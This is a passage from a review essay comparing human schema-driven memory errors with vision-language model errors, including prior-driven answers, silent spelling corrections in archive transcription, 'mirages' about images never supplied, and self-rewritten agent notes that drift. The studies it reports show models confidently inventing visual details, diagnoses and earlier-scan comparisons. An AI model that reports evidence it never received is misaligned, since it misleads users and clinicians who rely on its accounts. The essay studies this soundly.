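An unusual colour lowered accuracy on the first question by at most about four points. The models made many errors even with ordinary strawberries, typically by disagreeing about neighbouring hues such as gold and orange. Unusual sizes lowered accuracy slightly more, by four to eight points. The prior therefore has little remaining influence on these questions.

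The large effect is in the opposite direction. When shown a blue strawberry, the models usually failed to say that most strawberries are red, although they easily answered correctly when shown a red one. This error is the opposite of confabulation, because evidence about one strawberry displaced correct knowledge about strawberries in general.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also examined how the answer forms inside the network. A language model processes its input through a series of *layers*, each of which takes the numbers produced by the one before and revises them. Only the last layer's output normally becomes a prediction. In *early decoding*, researchers apply the model's final conversion step to an intermediate layer. If h is the list of numbers at layer l, σ the final rescaling and W the matrix that turns the result into a score for every token, the early prediction comes from

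W σ(hₗ)

Repeating this at each layer shows when "red" or "blue" takes the lead.

When the question was about this strawberry, the models generally favoured the pictured colour by the middle layers and kept to it. When it was about most strawberries, the usual colour often gained probability in the middle to late layers, but the pictured colour overtook it near the end. Which colour was more probable changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's colour examples but in only 11% of Janus-Pro's. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe this as competition between the prior and the image, and they could shift many answers towards either side by altering the numbers in these layers. Early decoding may misrepresent the earlier layers, because the final conversion step was trained on the last layer's output. Still, the readings suggest that a model can answer correctly even when the prior's answer was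 more probable a few layers earlier.

### An animal with an extra leg

Counting tasks produce almost the opposite result. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added one leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals, so that birds had three legs and mammals had five. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

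All five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about ordinary versions correctly. When the images were altered, they were right 2.1% of the time on animals, 2.3% on the rows and columns of game boards, 6.1% on logos, 9.3% on flags and 26.3% on missing or replaced chess pieces. Across all the tasks, 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the ordinary version. Random miscounting of an animal's legs would not produce the answer "four" so often. The models may not have counted the legs of ordinary animals either, even though they got those questions right.

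In one task, the researchers invented grids of dots or tally marks, so the models could not have learned from training what to expect. Each grid followed a regular pattern except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models gave the number implied by the surrounding pattern in 43.5% of their answers. The expectation came from the picture itself, much as a list of words about beds brings "sleep" to mind.

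Vo and colleagues tested whether the extra leg was too hard to see by training a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers for the language model. The classifier got the leg-counting task right 95.3% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about the five models tested, because outsiders cannot inspect the encoders of closed models such as o3. But it shows that an encoder can capture the extra leg, so the error can arise at a later stage.

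Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the share of usual answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. The second change is about twice as large as the first, so many of the answers that no longer followed the prior were still wrong. The background evidently strengthens the expectation, but the models still count poorly without it. Instructions to double-check or to rely only on the image made little difference. Worked examples of five-legged animals didn't help much either, and some models questioned whether the examples were valid. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so parts of the test are hard for people too.

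The models and methods differ, so any explanation of why the prior prevailed here but not with the strawberry is tentative. Colour may be stronger evidence than the number of legs, because it covers the whole object, while counting legs means finding each one and keeping track of the total. On the Bayesian account, the prior should have more influence when the evidence is weaker, and the evidence that reaches the part of the model that answers may be weak even if the encoder has registered the leg. The pictures also differ, since Golovanevsky and colleagues used white backgrounds, which an experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests would weaken the prior.

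Newer models do much better. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) used 128 questions from the same benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 62.8% correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 50.8% and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B 74.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 17.1% because they come from a smaller selection of questions, but the different selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The scores measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the remaining errors still lean towards the usual number. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its larger ones may do better.

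Part of the difficulty seems to be specific to each kind of object. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models got none of the altered animals right. After training on simple computer-drawn figures with varying numbers of legs, they got between 22% and 35% right. Their improvement on other altered objects was smaller and less consistent, which suggests that they learned mainly to check legs rather than to check images in general.

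### Correcting a historical document

In transcription, the usual thing is a correctly spelled word. Older text-recognition programs mainly try to identify the characters on the page. A vision-language model also predicts what text is likely to come next, which helps it read faded or damaged letters but can also lead it to replace a legible, unusual word with a more likely one.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of system on 175 scanned pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the text is typewritten, and some contains typing and spelling mistakes. If a model accepted free-form instructions, the researchers told it to preserve the spelling and not to invent missing text.

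Some models corrected the spelling anyway. Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, to the correct "abejas", but left "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanentes", unchanged. Gardella and colleagues found this inconsistency in several vision-language models. They give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often it happens. DocTR, a program of the older kind, did not appear to correct spelling, but it misread some letters. Surya, another vision-language model, corrected less than the others, but when letters in Spanish documents were unclear, it often chose English words, probably because it had learned more from English text.

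When Qwen changed "avejas" to "abejas", it made the text more conventional, as Bartlett's students did with strange material, though they worked from memory and Qwen was given an image of the page. The correction is only partly prior-driven, because Qwen had to read most of the word to identify it before using its knowledge of Spanish to supply the "b".

Such a change hardly affects the *character error rate*, the standard measure of transcription accuracy. This is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to recover the true text, divided by the length of that text. On a page of 2,000 characters, a silent one-character correction adds 0.05 percentage points. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median rate of all the systems, 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for DocTR.

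Spelling corrections rarely change the meaning, but the same tendency can replace one plausible word with another. Gardella and colleagues consider names and dates especially vulnerable because the surrounding text offers few clues to what they should be. Investigators use this archive to identify victims of the dictatorship, and they have no reason to check the scan if a wrong surname looks like an ordinary one.

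## What do models report when the evidence was never given?

When Qwen corrected "avejas", the page still supplied most of the word. Researchers can remove the evidence by asking a model about an image without sending one. Any visual detail in the answer must then come from the question's wording and what the model learned in training.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that were never supplied. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. Each question was plain text, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and didn't mention that the image was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged across the categories, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the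 time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage*. Later researchers also use the word when a model treats a blank or unrelated image as the one in question.

The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported the Texas plate number BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details to match. Gemini-3-Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish at one setting and Chinese at another. Prior-driven reports can therefore vary. The prior makes it likely that a photograph of a car shows a plate number, but does not determine which number.

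Small changes in wording had large effects. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence, and adding this instruction raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through the API, which suggests that the apps have some safeguard. But typing "Number of attachments: 1" before the question removed most of this difference. This is worrying because software could easily give a model the same false information after an upload fails.

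### Newer models and wrong images

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models, including several from autumn 2026, 1,116 questions about laboratory results with the images removed. On average, the models pointed out the missing image and gave no answer 9.2% of the time, but the rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Pointed out the missing image and gave no answer | Correct with images | Correct without images |
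|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored only 15.0%. Google's have not, and Gemini 4 Argon, the most accurate model when given images, almost never declined to answer when they were missing. Claude's figure is hard to compare because safety filters block many of its answers, and a blocked answer does not count as noticing the missing image.

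Some of the other 91% of responses were not mirages, because Han and colleagues counted a guess as an answer even if the model warned that it could not see the image. Their instructions also asked for an answer in a fixed format, which probably discouraged models from declining, though Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra declined about half the time under the same instructions.

A wrong image tests something slightly different, because the model does receive evidence, though not about the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired questions with a black image, an unrelated image from the same field or one from a different field. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty on 76% of these invalid inputs, Kimi-K3 on 92% and GPT-5.4 on 97%. (The published percentages are lower because they also count the valid inputs in the total.)

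These figures overstate the number of mirages. The language model that judged the answers had no information about what the image showed, so it also counted accurate descriptions of the wrong image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of judge with one that had a caption of the image. Across ten open-weight models, mirage rates were 70% to 98% with the first judge and 45% to 88% with the second. By the second measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from a different field. Evidently, the model was less likely to invent evidence when it had a real image, even an irrelevant one.

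### High scores without images

Models can also answer many questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six widely used benchmarks, with and without the pictures or videos. Without the visuals, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they kept the most on medical benchmarks.

Some of this accuracy is luck. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would get about 50% of these right, which is 71% of the score of a model that gets 70% with images. The share of accuracy kept without images also varies widely around the averages. Asadi and colleagues' counts of correct answers without images imply that Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

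Ahmed and colleagues measured luck more directly. They gave five models 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but random guessing by five models would have reached 70%. Open-ended questions are better evidence because a random guess is almost never right. At least one model was right on 17.5% of those, so models can get some answers from the text alone, though far fewer than the multiple-choice figure suggests.

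Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

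The small model had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, practice that the radiologists presumably lacked. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model has examined the X-rays, and a convincing explanation adds little to that evidence. The result also does not show that the small model could diagnose patients.

### Guessing and assuming

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without their images in two ways, either letting it assume an image was there or telling it the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. It was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On the benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, it did better in 23 subjects when left to assume an image, better in five when told to guess, and equally well in two.

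Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the question when told to guess, but also draws on less obvious patterns in how people write benchmark questions when left to assume there is an image. They found a similar effect with Gemini-3-Pro, which became more accurate on two benchmarks when the prompt included the benchmark's name.

This fits how language models use their context, since in training data a question about an image is usually followed by a confident answer, while a statement that the image is missing is more often followed by a refusal or a hedged guess. The framing could change which of these learned associations affect the answer. However, the guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the framing wasn't the only difference, and the comparison covers only one model. Some benchmark designers look for questions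 that don't need the image by asking a model to guess, but this may miss questions that the same model would get right if it weren't told the image was missing.

The two framings also produce different claims. A model told to guess writes something like "There was probably a telephone", while a model that assumes it was given an image writes "I saw a telephone". GPT-5.1's claims were correct more often under the second framing, although it had been given no image.

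Asking a model to check the image before answering can help. Miah and colleagues had models first classify each image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. Claude Opus 4.8 misclassified 15% of the unrelated or blank images as related, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4 and 79% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-11B. These rates count classifications, whereas the earlier ones count confident answers, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the stronger models could usually detect an unsuitable image when asked to, much as some models detected a stranger's face in a famous photograph only when shown the face alone.

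Extra reasoning seems to help less. *Look Light, Think Heavy*, a 2026 study of models that reason step by step, reports that they reflected more when important visual information was missing but still seldom declined to answer. Models also underestimate how much a missing input affects their answers. According to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), restoring a missing input changed the typical model's answers on 70.1% of items in a film dataset, while the typical prediction was below 10% for each of the study's four tasks. The prediction and the test used different prompts, which could account for some of the gap.

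### Why invented scans show disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose medical images without supplying any. The requests covered a photograph of a mole, an ECG, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, and each was repeated 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

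Ahmed and colleagues propose that mirages follow the distribution of noteworthy images. The relevant prior is about images that come with a request for a diagnosis, rather than how common each condition is in the population. People tend to photograph a mole because it worries them, and textbooks and medical collections include many pictures because they show disease. An invented melanoma can therefore be typical of the pictures people ask about, even though most moles are harmless.

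This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because neither group compared the invented diagnoses with the images in a model's training data. The request may also have encouraged the model to find disease, since it asked for a "final diagnosis" and falsely stated that there was one attachment. In the main experiment, Gemini-3-Pro reported a large stroke when asked to look for signs of one, whereas GPT-5, asked whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, reported that it was normal. GPT-5's answer could do as much harm as Gemini-3-Pro's if a patient's X-ray had failed to upload.

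### What the training objective rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way vision-language models learn. Let Q be a question, V the image it is about and A the correct answer. A model with weights θ gives each possible answer a a probability p_θ(a | q, v), where q and v are a particular question and image. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss

L(θ) = average of −log₂ p_θ(A | Q, V)

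The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Using base-2 logarithms measures it in bits.

Even the best possible model has some loss if the question and image leave the answer uncertain. This minimum is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. Ahmed and colleagues' first proposition is that the difference between the two best losses is exactly the information the image adds:

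L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here θ* is the best model overall, θ_text is the best model that ignores the image, and I(A; V | Q) is the *conditional mutual information*, which is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer, given the question.

Suppose the question is always "Is there a fracture?", the answer is "no" for 90% of the training images, and each image settles the matter. A model that reads the images perfectly has a loss of zero. One that ignores them can give "no" a probability of 0.9 every time, so its average loss is

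0.9 × (−log₂ 0.9) + 0.1 × (−log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

If 99% of the answers were "no", ignoring the images would add only 0.08 bits to the model's average loss, even though the model would miss every fracture. If the question instead asked for the total on an invoice, and there were 1,000 equally likely totals, ignoring the image would add about 10 bits.

Training therefore gives a model a strong incentive to examine an image only when the answer is hard to predict without it, as with an invoice. Ahmed and colleagues' tests partly fit this pattern. Images raised the five models' accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about documents but by only one point on a set of difficult medical questions. Without images, the models gave a definite answer to 39% of the document questions and 80% of the medical ones. But the document questions were open-ended and the medical ones multiple-choice.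 Within each format, the relationship between needing the image and declining to answer almost disappeared, so the format may explain much of the difference.

The first proposition explains why ordinary training may fail to correct a model that neglects images on predictable questions, but it does not show that real models ignore images. A model that uses the image has a lower loss whenever the image adds any information, and most models do much better with images than without.

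The second proposition deals with missing images directly. If every training example has the right image, the loss is the same whatever the model does without one. Training never rewards it for declining or penalises it for inventing something. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that would be likely for the question:

p_θ(a | q, ∅) = Σ p_θ(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q) ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*)

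Here ∅ stands for the missing image, and p̂(v | q) is how likely image v is for question q, based on the training data. The sum Σ is over all such images, and v* is the most likely one.

For example, suppose that for a request to diagnose a mole, the likely images are melanomas (60%), harmless moles (30%) and rashes (10%). Suppose too that the model would diagnose melanoma for 90% of the melanomas, 10% of the harmless moles and none of the rashes. With no image, the probability that it diagnoses melanoma is

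0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.57

If the model instead answered as though it had the single most likely image, the probability would be 0.9. The formula is therefore a good approximation only when one kind of image is much more likely than the rest. Gemini-3-Pro gave different diagnoses for the same request, which looks more like the average than like a single imagined image.

Only the first part of this proposition follows from the mathematics. The loss doesn't determine how the model behaves or whether it forms anything like a picture, and the idea that it averages over likely images is an assumption. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to detect mirages from a model's internal activity and suggest that some mirages involve false visual content inside the model, while others come straight from the text.

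Ahmed and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary training makes mirages worse. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions that all had the right image. Its accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Testing only on valid images would have missed this problem. Part of the increase may come from learning to give short answers, which leave little room to mention that the image is missing. Just instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%.

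### Comparisons with scans that do not exist

In radiology, training can directly reward models for inventing comparisons with earlier scans. Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports contain phrases such as "new from prior exam". Developers have often trained report-writing models on these reports paired with single X-rays, without the earlier scans. The model then has to predict the radiologist's phrase from an X-ray that cannot show what has changed.

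Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained MedGemma-4B in this way and tested it without earlier scans. They searched its reports for 33 words and phrases that suggest a comparison, such as "unchanged", "worsened" and "compared to". These appeared in 22.9% of the sections describing what the X-ray showed and 43.8% of those summarising the conclusions. The true rates of invented comparisons are probably somewhat lower, because the list includes words like "increased" and "developing" that a radiologist can use without referring to another scan.

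The second proposition does not apply here, because the evidence was also missing during training. The loss favoured mentioning an earlier scan whenever the radiologist had done so, so the model learned the comparison as a usual part of such reports.

To test this explanation, Kang and colleagues trained another copy of the model with earlier scans and reports where available, along with other information such as the reason for the examination. They then tested it with only the current X-ray. Comparison words became less common but still appeared in 10.7% of the descriptive sections and 25.8% of the summaries. The second model had apparently learned to make comparisons mainly when it had something to compare. The test cannot separate the effect of the earlier scans from that of the other information.

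## How much of schema theory carries over to models?

A schema can influence people as they take in a scene (encoding), keep it in memory (storage), recall it (retrieval) and decide what to mention (reporting). These four stages cover the five hypotheses Brewer and Treyens proposed in their office study. Each stage has a rough counterpart in a model, but the evidence for schema effects is much better at some stages than at others.

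### Encoding

A model encodes a picture or a text by converting it into lists of numbers. A schema effect at this stage would mean the model's expectations alter those numbers, for example by making the numbers for the stranger's face in the Kennedy photograph more like those for Kennedy's. Existing tests don't show whether this happens. Kimi-K3 often distinguished a replacement face from the original when it received the face alone, but it may have encoded the face less clearly when it received the full photograph.

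*Do You Remember?* (2026) reports almost no recoverable visual information in the numbers inside a language model, while an image-compression network kept a rough but recognisable version of the picture. The paper likens the compression network, but not the language model, to Bartlett's schematic memory. The language model had transformed the picture irreversibly. Some information about the picture must still have been there, since Golovanevsky and colleagues could read a strawberry's colour from a model's intermediate layers. The finding concerns how much of the picture survives, not whether expectations changed it.

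The case for a schema effect at encoding is currently weak, but a cleaner test is possible. In most language models, the model's representation of each token depends only on that token and those before it. A title can therefore change how the model encodes an obscure passage only if it comes before the passage. Bransford and Johnson used this kind of comparison, with the title before or after the passage, to study people, and it would separate encoding from later stages even better in a model.

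### Storage without forgetting

Schema theory predicts more errors after a delay because people's memory for details fades. A model's context does not fade, so researchers testing this part of the theory in models need another way to weaken the evidence.

A very long context is a poor substitute for delay. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, padded prompts with thousands of unsolved puzzles before asking models to solve a new one. When the prompts grew from about 99,000 tokens to about 790,000, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither drop was statistically significant. The models did not have to recall anything from early in the prompt, so this is only weak evidence about memory for old details. Similar items seem to do more harm than length. For example, GPT-4.1 confused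 pairs of invented names that it had seen in many combinations.

Degraded input, such as a blurred photograph or a faint page, is closer to a faded memory. Surya's English guesses at unclear Spanish letters are an example, but they do not show how errors change as a page gets harder to read.

Compression may be the closest counterpart in models to schema-based memory, because it discards detail and keeps the general meaning. Several hybrid models accepted most lures when they had only their compressed recurrent state. Some AI systems also compress their own records in ordinary use.

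### Agents that rewrite their own notes

An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks in a series of steps, usually with software tools. Many agents save lessons in a file and read it in later sessions. A language model rewrites the file as the agent gains experience. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the lessons stay useful.

Their main test uses puzzles in which a model must work out, from examples, the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Each rule combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven things to do to them, such as recolouring or mirroring. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes and gave it the correct solutions to learn from, so bad experience could not be to blame for bad notes. When each update covered all 19 puzzles at once, GPT-5.4 still solved 18 of them. When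 it updated its notes after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the body of the paper 54% is the success rate.)

The fall from 19 to 10 probably overstates the damage, because the puzzles were chosen for having been solved before, and some of those successes will have been luck. Over ten repeats, accuracy was 70.0% with notes written from the whole set and 55.8% with notes updated puzzle by puzzle. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, accuracy was 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain these differences, because each comparison used the same puzzles for both conditions.

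To find out what causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each of 400 updates, then tested it on new puzzles. It solved 38.6% of them without any notes.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its notes | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never reworded them | 64.0% |
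| Only added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original puzzles and solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The gain from hiding the old notes is the result most like a schema effect, because it suggests that existing generalisations distort how the model writes up new evidence. But hiding them helped only when the model updated its notes after every puzzle. With eight puzzles per update, it made the results somewhat worse.

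Stronger models have the problem too. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own notes freely. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without notes. With notes, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without notes. The score without notes is a fairer baseline than the peak, because the peak is the best of several measurements and some fall from it is likely by chance.

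### What the notes lost and gained

Zhang and colleagues also examined notes for a simulated household, where an agent does chores such as cooling an object and putting it on a table. GPT-5-nano rewrote these notes 200 times. After 20 rewrites, they still included the useful advice that the agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside anything. After 200, that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 notes contained an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final ones, and 19 without any.

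Other notes contained things that were never true. When GPT-5.4 was given failed programs alongside successful ones, it wrote a detailed rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, though no puzzle used such a rule. Zhang and colleagues traced the rule to a recurring line in the failed programs that erased the leftmost cell of a row.

In another run, a single note remained after ten passes through the 19 puzzles. It described removing a frame and hollowing out the objects inside it. GPT-5.4 then received a puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour. It treated that colour as the frame and failed all ten tests, although it passed all ten without the note. Although the note was in the context, it worked like a prior and led the model to find a familiar pattern in examples that did not contain it.

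Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found similar changes in notes about people. In one history, Sharon Brown aspires to set up a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. In the agent's note, she is already building the academy with that network's support. Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting. With Gemma, the share of notes that changed an event's timing rose from 8.4% at first writing to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share that changed an event's status as planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both figures passed 90%. The notes and settings also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

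### Are these changes like Bartlett's?

Bartlett had the same students retell a story repeatedly, and he also used *serial reproduction*, in which each person retells the previous person's version. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) describes serial reproduction as gradually changing the material to fit what people expect others to say. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) uses a similar chain with models, repeatedly translating a document through several languages and back.

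The rewritten notes resemble Bartlett's stories in some ways. One note about frames kept its outline almost word for word over many updates, while an optional step changed from mirroring the objects to recolouring them and then to moving them. The invented rule about letter strokes also looks like Bartlett's "effort after meaning", since it gave a sensible purpose to a mistake.

But Bartlett's students retold the story from memory, whereas the model has its old notes in front of it when it rewrites them. Forgetting therefore cannot explain the changes within a single update, though later updates may lack details that earlier ones discarded. The direction of change is also less clear. Replacing a canoe with a rowing boat made the story more conventional for English students, but lighting everything with a desk lamp is not a normal part of housework. Other notes became vaguer. For example,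 "max size" became a "derived per-object numeric attribute". To show that notes drift towards a model's prior, researchers would first have to measure that prior, as Brewer and Treyens used ratings of office objects to measure what people expect in an office.

Changes in certainty are a better candidate. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies how models distort the certainty of claims when they rewrite text. Distortion was 9% to 20% higher when the models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain it. That fits a pull towards the model's most probable output, although the paper leaves open whether chains of human writers would show the same pattern.

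Summaries sometimes lose details for reasons unrelated to how typical those details are. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes "summarization drift", in which repeated compression drops rare details and leaves a generic history, as schema theory would predict. But *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a summary by GPT-6 Luna that lost the name of someone's favourite skincare brand because of a word limit. As the summary grew, the name moved towards the end, and the software cut off everything past the limit.

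### Retrieval and reporting

For a model, the question serves as the retrieval cue. If an image comes before the question, the question cannot affect how a typical model encodes the image, so any difference in answers to different questions must arise after encoding. Kimi-K3 answered differently about the altered Truman photograph depending on whether the question was about authenticity or identity, which shows how large this effect can be.

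An irrelevant cue can also call up the wrong knowledge. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's stored notes linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total. Given a problem that mentioned Tuesday but explicitly ruled out doubling, the agent doubled the total anyway and answered 122. It then recognised that the correct answer was 61, so it could solve the problem.

Reporting concerns what a model will state as fact. Bao and colleagues told models that authentic photographs looked AI-generated. GPT-5.6 still judged 99.2% of them authentic, but the figure for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 84.4% to 62.7% for the same pictures. The instruction to check pictures against known facts also made many models more likely to answer "fake". This resembles Gauld and Stephenson's finding that instructions affect how much people add to a story.

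Retrieval and reporting are harder to separate in a model than in a person. Someone who didn't think to write down the skull can still recognise it, whereas a model's layers find information and choose words in the same computation. So although there is strong evidence that expectations affect answers after encoding, it seldom shows whether they affect retrieval or reporting.

### Four predictions

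Schema theory makes at least four predictions that researchers can test on models.

| Prediction | Example in people | Result in models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise with typicality | People are more confident of having seen an absent object if it belongs in an office | Supported |
| Errors rise as evidence weakens | False memories increase as details fade | Supported for missing or compressed evidence; untested for gradual weakening |
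| People or models notice violations | People look longer at objects that do not belong | Contradicted for many faces and counts; supported for colours and some objects |
| A changed cue changes the report | Readers recall new details of a house when they switch viewpoint | Supported |

Evidence for the first prediction includes tests with word lists and with five-legged animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that models' wrong answers about altered images often match what is usual. But most of these studies compare only usual and unusual items, while Brewer and Treyens showed that errors rose with an object's rated probability. A closer equivalent would be to ask a model how probable each object is before showing it the room, then check whether its false reports follow those probabilities.

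Results from tests with missing images support the second prediction, although some models often declined to answer. Weaker evidence should also produce more random errors, so a fuller test would weaken the evidence in steps and check whether the added errors tend towards the usual answer.

The third prediction holds up worst in models. They miss extra legs and replaced faces, and they are less likely to catch an altered person when they recognise the scene. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, showing models the original picture next to the altered one did not reliably help, and it made it harder for them to tell whether an object was present. But a model needs some expectation before anything can violate it. Kimi-K3 caught most of the swaps between famous people but only 2.4% of comparable edits that contradicted no known fact. The comparison with people is also unfair in one respect, because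 Bao and colleagues' edits are harder to see than a skull on a desk.

The evidence for the last prediction is weaker than it sounds, because any change in a prompt can change a model's answer. The house study found a more specific effect, which was that people recalled true details they had left out when they took a new viewpoint. The closest result in models is that most of them explained more of the alterations correctly when instructed to check known facts.

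### A shared pattern or a shared mechanism?

People and models could fit these predictions for different reasons. On the Bayesian account, any system that combines weak evidence with strong expectations will tend to err towards the usual. A shared pattern of errors is therefore evidence that people and models both rely on expectations, but not that they store or use them in the same way. Bao and colleagues call their result a "Mandela effect", the popular name for false memories that many people share, but they use the term for a pattern of behaviour.

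Even in people, schema-like errors do not prove that the mind stores schemas. Zhang and colleagues point out that stored instances can also produce such errors. Douglas Hintzman's 1986 model of human memory, for example, stores only records of individual experiences and combines them at recall.

The evidence for a shared mechanism would be stronger if the same changes in conditions affected people and models in the same way, but the results are mixed. Cao and colleagues found that both people and models remember less when there is more to remember, and remember more when items are repeated. But the fan effect lowered recognition of studied pairs in one experiment with people and not in GPT-4.1, and delay affects people's memory but not a model's unchanged context.

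### Is human memory the wrong comparison?

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that calling chatbot mistakes confabulation makes them harder to understand. They treat the word as a metaphor, which can help only if what we know about human minds carries over to chatbots. They argue that the metaphor is unclear because researchers define human confabulation in so many ways. Narrowing the definition to false memories would make it clearer, but people who confabulate in this sense seem to remember events from their own past, and a chatbot has no such experiences. People also confabulate to make sense of their lives when they talk to others, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

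Pantsar and Fabry also worry that such language encourages users to believe chatbots have intentions or feelings. They suggest plain terms such as "inaccurate" or "wrong" and challenge anyone who prefers the metaphor to explain what it adds.

Models do not remember as people do, but the label "wrong" does not cover correct answers that a model would have given whatever the evidence, which are also part of the problem. Finding these answers requires changing the evidence, and research on human memory has supplied ways to do this, including typical lures. These tests can be used even if the model has no past, because they require only that it received some evidence and that a tester can check whether its answer depends on that evidence.

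This reply justifies borrowing psychologists' experiments and predictions, but it is a much weaker reason to borrow the word "confabulation". "Prior-driven report" would describe the same behavior without suggesting anything about a chatbot's inner life.

### One task for people and models

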